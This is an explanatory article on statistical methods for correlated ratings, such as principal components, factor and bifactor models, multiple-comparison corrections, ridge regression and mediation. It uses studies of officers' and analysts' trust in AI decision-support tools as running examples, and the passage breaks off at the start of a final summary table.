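Parallel analysis is usually a better choice than the eigenvalue rule, but it is too strict when it tests components after a large first one. The first component leaves less variance for the others, while the random data used for comparison contain no such component. The Next Eigenvalue Sufficiency Test (NEST) addresses this. It starts like parallel analysis, but if the first eigenvalue passes, it generates new random data that contain one common factor before testing the second. *A Comparison of the Next Eigenvalue Sufficiency Test to Other Stopping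 Rules* (Caron, 2025) tested five methods on simulated questionnaires with 24 items and between one and eight factors. NEST was the most accurate overall, followed by parallel analysis, and both were almost always right when there were only one or two factors. These results may not apply to an analysis of just four ratings.

All these methods use only the ratings, so they cannot show which components predict the outcome. According to Jolliffe, the original idea was to test each component against the outcome, as with any other predictor. If only trust affects willingness, the expected *t* values for the four components in a study of 146 officers are about 6.1, −1.3, 2.7 and 1.6. A researcher using these tests would probably keep component 3, which accounts for 7.5% of the variance in the ratings, and drop component 2, which accounts for 18%.

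*Selecting principal components in regression* notes that dropping the smallest components is certain to reduce the variance of the estimates (when the unexplained variance is known), but that selecting by variance alone ignores the bias this can cause. Significance tests, however, are less able to detect the effects of small components, as Jolliffe's textbook *Principal Component Analysis* (2002) points out. A non-significant result for component 4 is therefore weak evidence that it has no effect. Choosing components by their significance also makes the remaining coefficients look more certain than they are, unless the researcher tests them again on new data.

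### Components and common factors

Researchers often confuse principal component analysis with factor analysis. Jolliffe's textbook blames this partly on software that offers principal components as an option within its factor analysis routine. A component is a sum of the ratings, including their random error. A common factor is an unobserved variable that is supposed to cause the correlations between them. In a model with one factor,

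rating = loading × factor + unique part.

The unique part contains random error and anything else that affects only that rating. Under the model, the correlation between two standardised ratings equals the product of their loadings.

In the Facewise example, a single factor explains all the correlations. If trust, benefit and credibility each have a loading of 0.837 and reversed risk has one of 0.478, the products of the loadings match the correlations in the matrix: 0.837 × 0.837 = 0.7 between any two of the first three ratings, and 0.837 × 0.478 = 0.4 between each of them and reversed risk. Component 2 appears because the factor explains only 23% of the variance in reversed risk (0.478²), and a component analysis must also account for the other 77%. It is therefore not evidence of a second attitude behind the ratings.

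Much of that 77% may be random error. If the single question about risk is only as reliable as a typical Jian item (0.57), error makes up about half the variance of component 2. A researcher who called this component "perceived risk" and found that it didn't predict willingness might conclude that risk doesn't matter, when the problem was that the question measured risk poorly.

The two methods also differ when ratings are uncorrelated. Four such ratings still have four principal components, each with an eigenvalue of 1, but no common factor.

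Principal components are suitable when a researcher only needs a few scores that summarise many answers, but factor analysis is better for finding out which attitudes might lie behind those answers. In *Trust in AI and Its Role in the Acceptance of AI Technologies*, Choung, David and Ross (2022) used factor analysis on Americans' answers about trust in smart technologies. They found two factors, which they called "human-like trust" (concerning the values behind the technology) and "functionality trust" (concerning its competence).

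### What the components mean

The weights depend on which questionnaires the researcher includes. In the example, trust has 27% of the total weight in component 1. Suppose the officers also fill in a second trust questionnaire, which correlates at 0.8 with the first and correlates with the other ratings exactly as the first does. The two trust scores together would then have 44% of the weight, although nobody had decided that trust should count for more. *The Principal Problem with Principal Components Regression* (Smith and Artigue, 2019) argues that using more variables makes the method's other problems worse.

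Researchers choose the names of components. Trust, benefit and credibility have the same weight in component 1, so "overall credibility" would be as accurate a name as "overall trust". If this component predicts willingness, officers with a more favourable opinion of Facewise are more willing to use it, but the result doesn't show which part of that opinion matters.

"Perceived risk" would be a misleading name for component 2 because high scores mean low risk, and because two officers who give the same risk rating get different scores if their other ratings differ. Component 2 correlates with reversed risk at 0.78, but component 1 also correlates with it at 0.62. Researchers often judge components by these correlations, which equal the weight multiplied by the square root of the eigenvalue. Some programs print the correlations and others print the weights, and either may be labelled "loadings".

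Researchers sometimes rotate components to make them easier to interpret, replacing them with other combinations that carry the same total variance. Here a rotation could produce one score that averages trust, benefit and credibility and another that is reversed risk. Both are easy to understand, but they correlate at 0.45, so the researcher would lose the uncorrelated predictors that components were used to provide. Jolliffe and Cadima warn that rotated components can also change considerably when the researcher keeps one more or one fewer.

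Components from different studies are hard to compare even when they have the same name, because each study calculates its own weights. If a second group of officers had the same opinions but answered the risk question more carelessly, reversed risk would correlate less with the other ratings and get a smaller weight in component 1. To get comparable scores, a researcher has to apply the first study's weights, averages and standard deviations to the answers in the second.

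## What did the study that chose principal components over regression find?

Salehi and colleagues studied whether high MAST ratings go with high trust. MAST's nine criteria come from the standards that US intelligence agencies use to judge analysts' reports, which include whether a report identifies its sources and explains its uncertainties. They posted their results as a preprint in 2023. The revised version, *Towards Trustworthy AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems* (Salehi, Ba and colleagues, 2024), corrects some of the figures.

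### Two versions of each system

The researchers built one version of Facewise to score high on MAST and another to score low. Only the high version displayed its confidence, warned of expired or altered identity documents, and had a page about its training data and reasoning.

READIT, the program for intelligence analysts, sorted news documents into topics and summarised them. In the high version, analysts could open the original documents, see how similar the topics were and read about how the system worked. The low version had little more than titles, summaries and simpler charts.

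The researchers recruited 152 officers at three airports and excluded six for very slow or inaccurate answers, leaving 73 for each version of Facewise. Eleven analysts from the Department of Homeland Security used the high version of READIT and twelve used the low version. The analysts had about an hour to find a terrorist plot in fictitious news reports and write 250 words about it.

These systems were modest by today's standards. READIT used BERT, an early language model, and the researchers improved some of its output by hand. We can therefore learn little about current AI from the average ratings, but the statistical problems are the same.

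Afterwards, participants rated each MAST criterion from 1 to 4, for a total between 9 and 36. They also filled in the Jian scale, Chancey and colleagues' trust scale, three credibility items, and one question each about risk and benefit. Alpha was 0.91 for MAST with both systems, 0.96 for Chancey and colleagues' scale, and 0.92 for credibility. For the Jian scale, it was 0.90 with Facewise and 0.92 with READIT.

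| Average | Facewise, high and low | *p* | READIT, high and low | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAST total | 26.5 and 21.0 | below 0.001 | 27.8 and 19.9 | 0.002 |
| Trust (Jian) | 4.62 and 4.18 | 0.023 | 5.11 and 4.42 | 0.119 |
| Trust (Chancey) | 4.26 and 4.00 | 0.188 | 4.57 and 3.73 | 0.135 |
| Risk | 2.67 and 3.10 | 0.021 | 2.55 and 3.33 | 0.05 |
| Benefit | 3.37 and 3.01 | 0.031 | 3.45 and 3.00 | 0.303 |
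| Credibility | 4.31 and 4.23 | 0.712 | 5.39 and 4.44 | 0.033 |
| Performance | 77% and 75% correct | 0.097 | 2.82 and 3.33 out of 5 | 0.505 |

The high version of Facewise got significantly better ratings on all nine MAST criteria, and the high version of READIT did on six. Officers found the two versions of Facewise about equally credible, possibly because both made similar mistakes.

The researchers wanted the versions to be equally easy to use, and found no significant difference in usability. For READIT, this is weak evidence that the versions were equally usable. Analysts rated the low version's usability at 3.90 out of 5 and the high version's at 3.49. That difference is about half a standard deviation, which is usually too small to be statistically significant in a study of 23 people.

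### Why the two trust scales disagreed

By the usual 5% standard, the high version of Facewise increased trust on the Jian scale (*p* = 0.023) but not on Chancey and colleagues' scale (*p* = 0.188). Salehi and colleagues suggest that wording may explain this, since the Jian scale has both positive and negative items and the other has only positive ones. They cite earlier research in which negative trust items produced more variable answers. But more variable answers would usually make an effect harder to detect, and Jian scores varied slightly less overall than scores on the other scale.

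Only one of the two results was significant, but this is weak evidence that the scales responded differently. The averages and standard deviations imply that the groups differed by 0.39 standard deviations on the Jian scale and 0.21 on the other. If the two scales correlate at 0.8 within each group, the gap between these two effects is not statistically significant (*p* ≈ 0.10).

If the scales did give different results, their content could plausibly explain why. The document checks and confidence scores may have made officers less suspicious of Facewise without convincing them that it performed better. Since later research found two factors in the Jian scale, a reanalysis could compare the two versions separately on its negative and positive items.

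### Better ratings without better performance

Officers with the high version of Facewise were slightly but not significantly more accurate, and they took 13.3 seconds per decision instead of 11.3. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy runs from about −0.5 to 4.5 percentage points, so the study rules out a large improvement but not a small one.

Facewise was more than 95% accurate on easy pairs and around 60% accurate on difficult ones. According to the preprint, half of the 80 pairs were easy and half difficult, so the program's overall accuracy was about 78%. Officers using either version were therefore about as accurate as the program would have been alone.

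The READIT result is much less certain. On this five-point scale for written reports, the confidence interval runs from about 2.1 points worse with the high version to 1.1 points better. The preprint and the published version also describe the scoring differently, although they report identical averages. In the preprint, four researchers rated the reports and averaged their scores. In the published version, two researchers rated them, agreed 73.91% of the time and used the lower score when they disagreed.

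### How MAST ratings relate to the other ratings

Before using principal components, the researchers related each rating to MAST separately. For Facewise, MAST shared 31% of its variance with the Jian scale, 37% with Chancey and colleagues' scale, 33% with benefit, 30% with credibility and 14% with risk. For READIT, the shares ranged from 42% for benefit to 70% for credibility.

The reported slope for READIT's risk rating has to be wrong. Both versions of the paper state that a one-point increase in the MAST total would lower perceived risk by 4.9 points, but a rating on a scale from 1 to 5 can fall by at most 4. The −4.9 must be the change in the MAST total per point of risk. The standard deviations confirm this, and imply that perceived risk was about 0.11 points lower for each extra MAST point. The preprint also gave Facewise's risk slope as the change in MAST per point of risk (−2.2).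 The published version replaced that with the change in risk per MAST point (−0.067), but left READIT's −4.9 unchanged.

These slopes describe differences between people, and do not predict what a better design would achieve. The high version of Facewise scored 5.5 points more on MAST than the low one. If the slopes described the effect of design, multiplying them by 5.5 should give the differences between the two versions:

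| Rating of Facewise | Slope per MAST point | Slope × 5.5 | Actual difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (Jian) | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Trust (Chancey) | 0.12 | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| Credibility | 0.11 | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Benefit | 0.091 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Risk | −0.067 | −0.37 | −0.43 |

The prediction is roughly right for risk and for trust on the Jian scale, but far too high for credibility. Officers who gave Facewise higher MAST ratings also found it more credible, but a design that raised MAST ratings did not make it noticeably more credible. Officers' general opinion of the program could produce this pattern by influencing both ratings.

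### Was multiple regression inappropriate?

Salehi and colleagues wanted to use multiple regression to confirm how MAST related to the other ratings, but considered those ratings too highly correlated. They instead used the first two principal components, which explained 84.06% of the variance for Facewise and 87.66% for READIT (87.65% in the published version). They describe the first component as an overall average of the ratings, with risk counting negatively, and the second as mainly about risk. MAST totals were related to the first component, with an *R*² of 0.41 for Facewise and 0.74 for READIT, but not significantly to the second.

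It is not clear from the text which variable was the outcome. Some passages describe the components as predictors of MAST, while another has MAST predicting the first component. The reported slopes, 0.19 for Facewise and 0.26 for READIT, settle the matter. The group figures imply that MAST totals for Facewise had a standard deviation of about 6.4. A component of five standardised ratings can have a standard deviation of at most √5, or 2.24. If the component had been the predictor, the slope would therefore have been at least

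√0.41 × 6.4 / 2.24 = 1.8.

A slope of 0.19 is possible only if the component was the outcome and MAST was the predictor. The same calculation for READIT gives a minimum slope of 2.5, but the reported slope is 0.26.

MAST was the only predictor and the correlated ratings were part of the outcome, so collinearity could not have made the slope less precise. The researchers therefore did not need principal components to avoid collinearity in the model they fitted, though a single summary score was still convenient.

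READIT's test statistic has another error. Both versions report *F*(1,144) = 60.07. The second number in brackets should be the number of people minus two, so 144 fits the 146 officers, but the figure for the 23 analysts should be *F*(1,21). Using 21 also gives the reported *R*², since 60.07 / (60.07 + 21) = 0.74, while 144 would give only 0.29. The result is probably sound, but with so few analysts the 95% confidence interval for *R*² runs from about 0.48 to 0.88.

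### What a multiple regression could have shown

Collinearity would have mattered in a regression that used the five ratings to predict MAST. The paper reports no VIFs, but the variance shares set a lower limit. The variances of all five components add up to 5, and the average VIF of the five ratings equals the average of 1 divided by each component's variance. For Facewise, the last three components share 15.94% of the total, or 0.797. The average VIF is smallest if those three have equal variances of 0.266 and the first two have equal variances of 2.10:

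(2 / 2.10 + 3 / 0.266) / 5 ≈ 2.4.

For READIT, the minimum average VIF is about 3.1. The first component was larger than the second, so the real averages must have been higher. The slopes imply that the first component had a variance of about 3.5 for Facewise and 3.9 for READIT, which raises the minimums to roughly 2.6 and 3.4. Individual VIFs may have been well above these averages, especially for the two trust scales.

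Despite these limits, a multiple regression might still have been suitable for Facewise. With 146 officers, an *R*² of 0.41 and a VIF of 2.4, the confidence interval for a standardised coefficient would extend about 0.20 on either side of the estimate, compared with 0.13 if the ratings were uncorrelated. That is wide, but narrow enough to detect a fairly large coefficient. For READIT, with 23 analysts, an *R*² of 0.74 and a VIF of 3.1, the interval would extend about 0.46 on either side. It would extend 0.26 even if the ratings were uncorrelated, so the small sample was a serious problem regardless of the correlation.

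The choice of method also changed what the study tested. A multiple regression tests whether MAST is related to trust among people who give the same ratings of credibility, benefit and risk. Random error in those ratings could have made the regression's result misleading, but the first component cannot be used to test that relationship at all because it combines all five ratings. If the ratings have equal weights, the two trust scales make up 40% of the component, only because the researchers used two questionnaires for trust. The result supports the conclusion that people with a favourable opinion of a system also rate it highly on MAST, but does not show that MAST measures trust in particular.

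### What the second component meant

In the published version, Salehi and colleagues report that the second component had notable positive weights only for risk and benefit, and that the weight for risk was larger. They interpret this as a sign that participants weighed risks against benefits. But a high score on this component means that a participant saw both high risk and high benefit. Someone who weighs one against the other should be more favourable when benefit is high and risk is low, which fits the first component, where risk and benefit have opposite signs.

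Such a component could appear for less interesting reasons. Risk and benefit were the only ratings based on a single question, and the two questions had almost the same wording and the same five-point scale, so a habit of choosing high numbers could have raised both answers. Random error in these answers would also have added to the component's variance. The slopes and variance shares imply that this variance was only about 0.7 for Facewise and 0.5 for READIT. The rule that keeps components with an eigenvalue of at least 1 would have excluded it from both analyses.

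The researchers also suggest that MAST may not capture how people weigh risks against benefits, because it was unrelated to the second component. This does not follow either. For Facewise, MAST correlated at about 0.58 with benefit and −0.38 with risk. In a component that adds benefit and risk together, these correlations partly cancel, so the component can be unrelated to MAST even though benefit and risk are each related to it.

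### Using MAST to validate MAST

The researchers used the MAST checklist both to design the systems and to evaluate them, so a system built to score high might naturally do so. In the preprint, they reply that people in an experiment gave the ratings, not the researchers, and that this internal check is a first step towards testing MAST on other systems. The published version adds that the participants did not help design the systems or develop MAST, so they had no reason to favour the versions built to score high.

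Independent raters remove one source of bias, but each MAST question came with a description of the version participants had used, which helped them answer. Officers with the low version of Facewise read that it "does not give any information on how its recommendation is determined" before rating how well it helped them understand its results. A low rating is therefore to be expected, and is better evidence that people understood the description than that the question is valid.

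An earlier test of READIT shows how much people can infer from a description. Cohen, Kim and colleagues (2024) report in *PADTHAI-MM* that 43 people recruited online watched a presentation of a planned version for monitoring social media, but could not use it. The 17 who saw the high version still reported more trust than the other 26 and gave higher ratings on eight of the nine MAST criteria.

However, the circular design explains little of the correlation between MAST and trust, because pooling the two versions hardly strengthened it. The group averages and standard deviations imply that the correlation between MAST and the Jian scale was about 0.54 among officers with the same version of Facewise, compared with 0.56 overall. For READIT, it was about 0.77 within versions and 0.78 overall. The correlation within versions could still come from a general attitude or from answering all the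 questions in one session.

### Components of system features

PADTHAI-MM is a step-by-step method for designing AI systems with MAST. To test it, Cohen and colleagues reanalysed the same 23 analysts' ratings of READIT to find out which of its features supported each part of Chancey and colleagues' trust scale: process, purpose and performance.

The analysts had not rated the features separately, so the researchers constructed a score for each feature from the analysts' MAST ratings. MAST divides its criteria into more specific statements. Team members voted on which statements concerned process, purpose or performance, and included any statement that got at least one vote. They also listed which statements each feature addressed. A feature's score was the sum of an analyst's ratings on the relevant statements. For example, if the topic timeline addressed four statements and an analyst rated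 each at 2, its score was 8.

The researchers then calculated principal components of the feature scores for each part of trust. They kept enough components to carry at least 80% of the variance, and ignored any feature whose loading was between −0.3 and 0.3. Finally, they used the components to predict the trust ratings. Two components explained 38% of the variance in performance ratings and 62% in purpose ratings. Multiplying the loadings by the regression coefficients gave these results for individual features:

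| Feature of READIT | Process | Purpose | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page about the system | 0.48 | 0.68 | – |
| Topic similarity chart | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Topic clusters | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Document summaries | 0.25 | 0.33 | – |
| Topic timeline | – | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Topic filter | – | 0.41 | – |

Using principal components was better justified here than in the original analysis, because the correlated scores were predictors and there were eight of them for only 23 people. But the scores partly correlate by construction, because one statement can count towards several features. If an analyst rates that statement higher, the scores of all those features rise, whatever the analyst thinks of each one.

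This makes the table hard to interpret. Cohen and colleagues take the 0.68 to mean that raising the score of the page about the system by one standard deviation raises the purpose rating by 0.68 points, with the other predictors held constant. But the features share statements, so one feature's score often cannot change while the others stay the same. The figure also comes from only two components, which can spread one feature's relationship with trust over several others. The page existed only in the high version, so the twelve analysts who used the low version received a score for a page they had never seen.

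A feature with a blank cell may still have been related to trust. If the squared loadings of each component add up to 1, a component that weighted all eight features equally would give each a loading of 0.354. A feature with a loading of 0.29 would be blank in the table, even though that is more than four fifths of the equal-weight loading.

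## What can be used instead of principal components?

The best replacement for principal components depends on what the researcher wants to know. Comparing two versions of Facewise requires a different analysis from finding out whether trust matters more than credibility. Sometimes ordinary regression is the best choice, even if the researcher was trying to avoid it.

### Keeping the full regression

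Suppose officers' use of Facewise correlates at 0.6 with trust and at 0.5 with credibility, and the two ratings correlate with each other at 0.8. In a regression on both ratings, the standardised coefficient of trust is

(0.6 − 0.8 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.8²) = 0.556,

and the coefficient of credibility is 0.056. Together the ratings explain 36.1% of the variance in use (*R*² = 0.361). With 146 officers, the 95% confidence intervals run from 0.34 to 0.78 for trust and from −0.16 to 0.28 for credibility.

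Vanhove would accept these wide intervals, because most attempts to narrow them bias the coefficients or change what they mean. For example, some researchers subtract from credibility whatever trust predicts and enter only the remainder. Trust then has a coefficient of 0.6, because the regression attributes everything the two ratings share to trust. If they adjust trust instead, credibility has a coefficient of 0.5 rather than 0.056, so whether credibility seems to matter depends on which rating they adjust.

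Vanhove's case is convincing when the question is how use differs between officers with the same credibility rating but different trust ratings. It is weaker when the question is about the constructs, because the intervals don't allow for random error in the ratings.

### Ratings as outcomes

A researcher can analyse each rating as a separate outcome to find out whether a system changes people's reactions. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) did this with 166 people who imagined being patients and watched a video of a technician scanning a leg for blood clots. The technician worked without AI, asked an AI to check the scan, or had an AI monitor it automatically. In half the videos, the technician made two errors and then corrected them.

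The researchers combined their data with data from 157 people in an earlier study of academic advising. Errors lowered all eight ratings of the human expert, including expertise, integrity and trust.

Testing eight ratings makes it more likely that at least one result will be significant by chance, so Kim and colleagues corrected their *p*-values in two ways. Holm's method limits the chance of even one false positive. It multiplies the smallest *p*-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is more lenient and limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. It multiplies the smallest *p*-value by the number of tests, the second smallest by half that number, the third by a third of it, and so on. Both methods also include a step that keeps the adjusted values in order.

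All eight effects of errors remained significant after either correction. But an effect of the type of AI support on perceived expertise, found when analyzing only people who had seen an AI, did not remain significant.

The same corrections make a difference to the results for the two versions of Facewise:

| Rating of Facewise | Original *p* | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.021 | 0.105 | 0.052 |
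| Trust (Jian) | 0.023 | 0.105 | 0.052 |
| Benefit | 0.031 | 0.105 | 0.052 |
| Trust (Chancey) | 0.188 | 0.376 | 0.235 |
| Credibility | 0.712 | 0.712 | 0.712 |

None of the five differences is significant after correction, although three come close with the lenient method. If the study had used only the Jian scale for trust, it would have had four tests, and the Benjamini-Hochberg value for risk, trust and benefit would have been 0.041. Researchers should therefore decide which tests belong together before they see the results.

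Another option is to test all the ratings at once with a multivariate analysis of variance, which tests whether the two versions differ on any weighted combination of the ratings. Suppose there are 73 officers in each group, trust and credibility correlate at 0.8 within groups, and a new version raises trust by 0.3 standard deviations but leaves credibility unchanged. A separate test of trust gives *p* ≈ 0.07, while the multivariate test gives *p* ≈ 0.01, because two ratings that usually move together are unlikely to differ this much by chance. If both ratings rise by 0.3 standard deviations, however, the multivariate test gives *p* ≈ 0.17. A significant result also doesn't show which rating changed.

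Multivariate models are more useful for testing whether a system affects one rating more than another. In the study by Kim and colleagues, errors significantly lowered trust in the human expert but not trust in the AI. The researchers note that they did not test the difference between these two effects, so they could not conclude that one was larger. Correlated ratings make such a test more precise. At a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference between two effects is 63% as large as that of either effect.

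### One score for a general attitude

A planned average is the simplest way to test whether officers with a more favourable opinion of Facewise use it more. Before collecting data, the researcher decides to reverse-score risk, standardise the ratings and average them. The ratings get equal weights, which, unlike the weights of a principal component, do not depend on the sample. A researcher with two trust questionnaires can average them first, so that trust doesn't count twice.

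In the example, the average of trust and credibility explains 33.6% of the variance in use, while the two ratings as separate predictors explain 36.1%. With 146 officers, this difference is statistically significant (*p* ≈ 0.02), so averaging hides the fact that trust is more closely related to use than credibility is. If the difference were negligible, the average would be a good summary.

A common factor improves on an average by allowing for random error and making predictions that the data can contradict. In the principal components example, trust, benefit and credibility each had a loading of 0.837 and reversed risk had one of 0.478. If the factor correlates with use at 0.6 and is the only link between the ratings and use, each of the first three ratings should correlate with use at 0.50 and reversed risk at 0.29. A correlation of 0.50 for reversed risk would mean that perceived risk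 is related to use in some other way too.

### Combining a general attitude with specific ones

In a bifactor model, each item depends on a general factor (the overall attitude), one specific factor such as trust or perceived risk, and error. If a trust item loads 0.7 on the general factor and 0.4 on the trust factor, the general factor explains 49% of its variance, the trust factor explains 16%, and the other 35% is error or unique to the item. The factors are uncorrelated, so a researcher can predict use from all of them together without collinearity.

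Bifactor models seem ideal for the four ratings, but they fit almost any set of positively correlated items well. Most of the evidence comes from intelligence tests, where the main alternative is a higher-order model. In that model, general intelligence affects test scores only through narrower abilities, such as verbal ability. *The Bifactor Model Fits Better Than the Higher-Order Model* compared the two on many sets of mental tests, and the bifactor model fit better in 164 of 166 comparisons.

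In *Why Do Bi-Factor Models Outperform Higher-Order g Factor Models?*, Kan, Psychogyiopoulos and colleagues (2024) explain that a higher-order model is a bifactor model with extra restrictions on the loadings, so the bifactor model can't fit worse. The bifactor model is also flexible enough to fit data that neither model describes correctly. Kan and colleagues simulated 1,000 datasets from each of three models: a bifactor model, a higher-order model and a network in which abilities influence one another directly. They found no bias in the measures of fit, but data from such a network could explain why bifactor models usually fit better.

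The same could happen with Facewise. People who trust it might find its results more believable and therefore see it as more useful, without any general attitude behind their ratings. A bifactor model could still fit those ratings well, so good fit is weak evidence that a general attitude exists.

A bifactor model can also fit well but give impossible estimates. *Psychometric validation of Utrecht Work Engagement Scale-Student-9 in Chinese undergraduate students* fitted one to 498 students' answers and got an excellent CFI of 0.988. But the average standardised loading on one specific factor was 1.365, and no loading in such a model can exceed 1. Like other factor models, a bifactor model needs several questions about risk.

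### Does trust add anything beyond credibility?

Westfall and Yarkoni recommend a structural equation model because random error in the credibility score can make trust look influential. It combines a factor model, which separates each construct from the errors in its items, with a regression that uses the constructs as predictors.

When a construct has only one question or score, the researcher has to assume its reliability. The error variance is then (1 − reliability) × the variance of the score. If risk ratings have a variance of 1.2 and an assumed reliability of 0.57, the error variance is 0.43 × 1.2, or 0.52. Westfall and Yarkoni suggest repeating the analysis with a range of assumed reliabilities. For the trust and credibility example, with the same reliability for both and no error in the measure of use, this gives:

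| Assumed reliability | Correlation between constructs | Coefficient of trust | Coefficient of credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.63 | −0.02 |
| 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.78 | −0.17 |
| 0.85 | 0.94 | 1.23 | −0.61 |
| 0.80 | 1.00 | None | None |

If the reliability is 0.80, trust and credibility are the same construct, and their coefficients can't be estimated separately. If it is slightly higher, the coefficients are large, have opposite signs and are very uncertain. A researcher who doesn't know whether the reliability is 0.80 or 0.95 therefore can't say much about what trust adds.

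Westfall and Yarkoni applied this check to their personality data. The two questionnaires' agreeableness scores both predicted illegal drug use only if each had a reliability of at least 0.92. The estimated reliabilities were 0.73 and 0.79.

Allowing for error also requires more people. This table shows roughly how many Westfall and Yarkoni found necessary for an 80% chance of detecting what trust adds, if trust and credibility overlap strongly and only credibility contains random error:

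| Correlation of trust with use, credibility held constant | No error in credibility | Reliability of 0.8 | Reliability of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 80 | 180 | 1,200 |
| 0.2 | 200 | 400 | 2,300 |
| 0.1 | 800 | 1,600 | Tens of thousands |

Random error in the trust score would raise these numbers further. When the overlap was small, a reliability of 0.8 required no more people than perfect measurement.

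The results also depend on the usual model's assumptions that each item belongs to only one construct and that errors in trust items are unrelated to errors in credibility items. If some officers choose high numbers for everything, their errors are related, and the model wrongly counts this habit as a correlation between the constructs.

### How much does each rating contribute?

When ratings are correlated, there is no single correct way to divide the explained variance between them. Nathans, Oswald and Nimon (2012), in *Interpreting Multiple Linear Regression*, recommend using several methods together. Commonality analysis separates the variance that only one rating explains from the variance that several could explain. In the example, credibility alone explains 0.250 of the variance in use, and adding trust raises this to 0.361, so 0.111 is unique to trust. Trust alone explains 0.360,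 so 0.001 is unique to credibility. Either rating could explain the remaining 0.249.

Dominance analysis divides the whole *R*² between the ratings. For each rating, the researcher averages how much it adds to every possible combination of the others:

| | Trust | Credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Added when entered first | 0.360 | 0.250 |
| Added when entered second | 0.111 | 0.001 |
| Average | 0.236 | 0.126 |

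With two ratings, dominance analysis gives each its unique share plus half the common share. About 99% of credibility's 0.126 is therefore variance that trust could explain just as well. Someone who saw only the averages might conclude that credibility makes its own contribution, about half as large as trust's.

Commonality analysis avoids this mistake, but its results become harder to interpret as ratings are added. Nathans and colleagues explain that *p* predictors produce 2^*p* − 1 shares, so four ratings produce 15. Some shares can be negative, which happens when one rating improves another's prediction by removing variance unrelated to the outcome.

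Neither method can make up for leaving out an important predictor, and dominance analysis is unsuitable when one rating affects the outcome through another, according to *Tools to support interpreting multiple regression in the face of multicollinearity* (2012).

Rankings can also change from sample to sample. *Predicting self-rated mental and physical health* checked its dominance rankings by drawing 1,000 new samples from its data and counting how often the same order appeared. In the Facewise example, trust would rank first in about 99% of samples of 146 officers, but in samples of 23 (the number of analysts who tested READIT), credibility would rank first roughly one time in five.

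Researchers sometimes conclude that trust is the better predictor because its coefficient is significant and credibility's is not. Westfall and Yarkoni found that this reasoning can be wrong more than half the time when the two predictors are equally good. The correct approach is to test the difference between the coefficients, which here is 0.50, with a confidence interval from about 0.08 to 0.92.

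### Ridge regression for prediction

An airport that only wants to predict which officers will use Facewise doesn't need to know which rating matters. It can use ridge regression, which accepts some bias in exchange for estimates that vary less between samples. An ordinary regression chooses the coefficients that make the squared prediction errors as small as possible. Ridge regression minimises

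average squared error + *k* × (sum of the squared coefficients).

The second term penalizes large coefficients, and a larger *k* strengthens the penalty. Researchers usually choose *k* by cross-validation. They fit the model to some of the officers with several values of *k*, then keep the value that gives the best predictions for the other officers.

In the example, a *k* of 0.2 lowers the coefficient of trust from 0.556 to 0.40 and raises that of credibility from 0.056 to 0.15. The ratings still explain 35.2% of the variance in use in the same sample, down from 36.1%.

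Ridge regression shrinks the effects of small components rather than removing them. The average of trust and credibility keeps 90% of its effect, and the difference between them keeps 50%. A regression on the first principal component alone would keep all of the average's effect and none of the difference's.

The ridge penalty nearly triples the coefficient for credibility, so the coefficients are a poor guide to which rating matters. Vanhove found the same pattern in simulations with strongly correlated predictors, where ridge regression moved the weaker coefficient away from zero and the stronger one towards it. He also notes that statisticians disagree about how useful standard errors and confidence intervals are for this method.

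### Why a mediation model cannot show which judgement came first

In a mediation model, one variable affects another through a third. Alipanahzadeh, Eikefjord and Korbmacher (2026) used one in *Exploring the impact of patients' risk-benefit and knowledge perceptions on trust*, a survey of 961 Americans about AI tools that analyse medical images. They proposed that perceived risk, perceived benefit and knowledge of AI affect trust, which in turn affects people's intention to let their clinicians use these tools. Adding trust to the model raised the explained variance in intention from 68% to 74%, which they say shows that trust plays a critical role.

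The extra six points of explained variance come from the part of trust that risk, benefit and knowledge do not predict, which could include confidence in hospitals or a general liking for technology. The increase is therefore not evidence that the other ratings have their effects through trust. If those three ratings determined trust completely, adding trust would not raise the explained variance, even if all their effects passed through it.

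The published correlations fit the opposite order equally well. People may see more benefit in these tools because they trust them:

| Proposed order | First path | Second path | Indirect relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit → trust → intention | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| Trust → benefit → intention | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.23 |

The first row uses the paths that Alipanahzadeh and colleagues report, and the second comes from a regression on their correlations. In that regression, the four predictors together explain about 75% of the variance in intention. The other three explain 69% without trust and 72% without benefit. People may also decide first that they want their clinicians to use AI, and then rate its trustworthiness and benefits to match.

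Alipanahzadeh and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 867 people to have a 99% chance of detecting paths of 0.2. A sample of that size makes the estimates precise, but even a larger one would not show which judgement came first, because people gave all the ratings in one session. The researchers acknowledge that their design limits conclusions about causes and call for experiments or studies that follow people over time.

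### Experiments that change one rating at a time

To study causes, a researcher can give officers different information about Facewise at random:

- Half learn that a colleague will check every match, which should lower perceived risk.
- Half learn that the program shortens queues, which should raise perceived benefit.
- Half see its results in polished wording and the others in clumsy wording, which should affect credibility.

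If the researcher assigns each of the three pieces of information independently, there are eight combinations, and the pieces are almost uncorrelated even if the ratings correlate at 0.8. Each comparison also uses data from every officer. With 146 officers, the confidence interval for each difference in use would extend about 0.33 standard deviations on either side. The researcher would need about 790 officers to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations.

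An experiment that varies an AI system's features does not directly vary people's ratings of it. In their descriptions of robots and cars, Rahman and colleagues separately varied how much the machine does on its own and how serious a failure would be. But they measured perceived risk and benefit and used a regression to relate them to people's ethical concerns, so that part of their study has the same limits as any other survey.

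Information about one quality can also change opinions of another. In experiments by Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, telling people about a technology's benefits changed how risky they thought it was. The researcher should therefore collect all four ratings after giving the information. If news about shorter queues also lowers perceived risk, the experiment shows how the news affects use, but not the separate effect of perceived benefit.

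Even if the information changes only one rating, it may also affect use in ways that don't involve that rating. Officers who know that a colleague will check every match may use Facewise more because they feel less responsible for mistakes, rather than because they think it is less risky. An airport deciding whether to introduce such checks needs to know only their total effect on use, which the experiment does estimate.

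### Choosing a method

| Question | Method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
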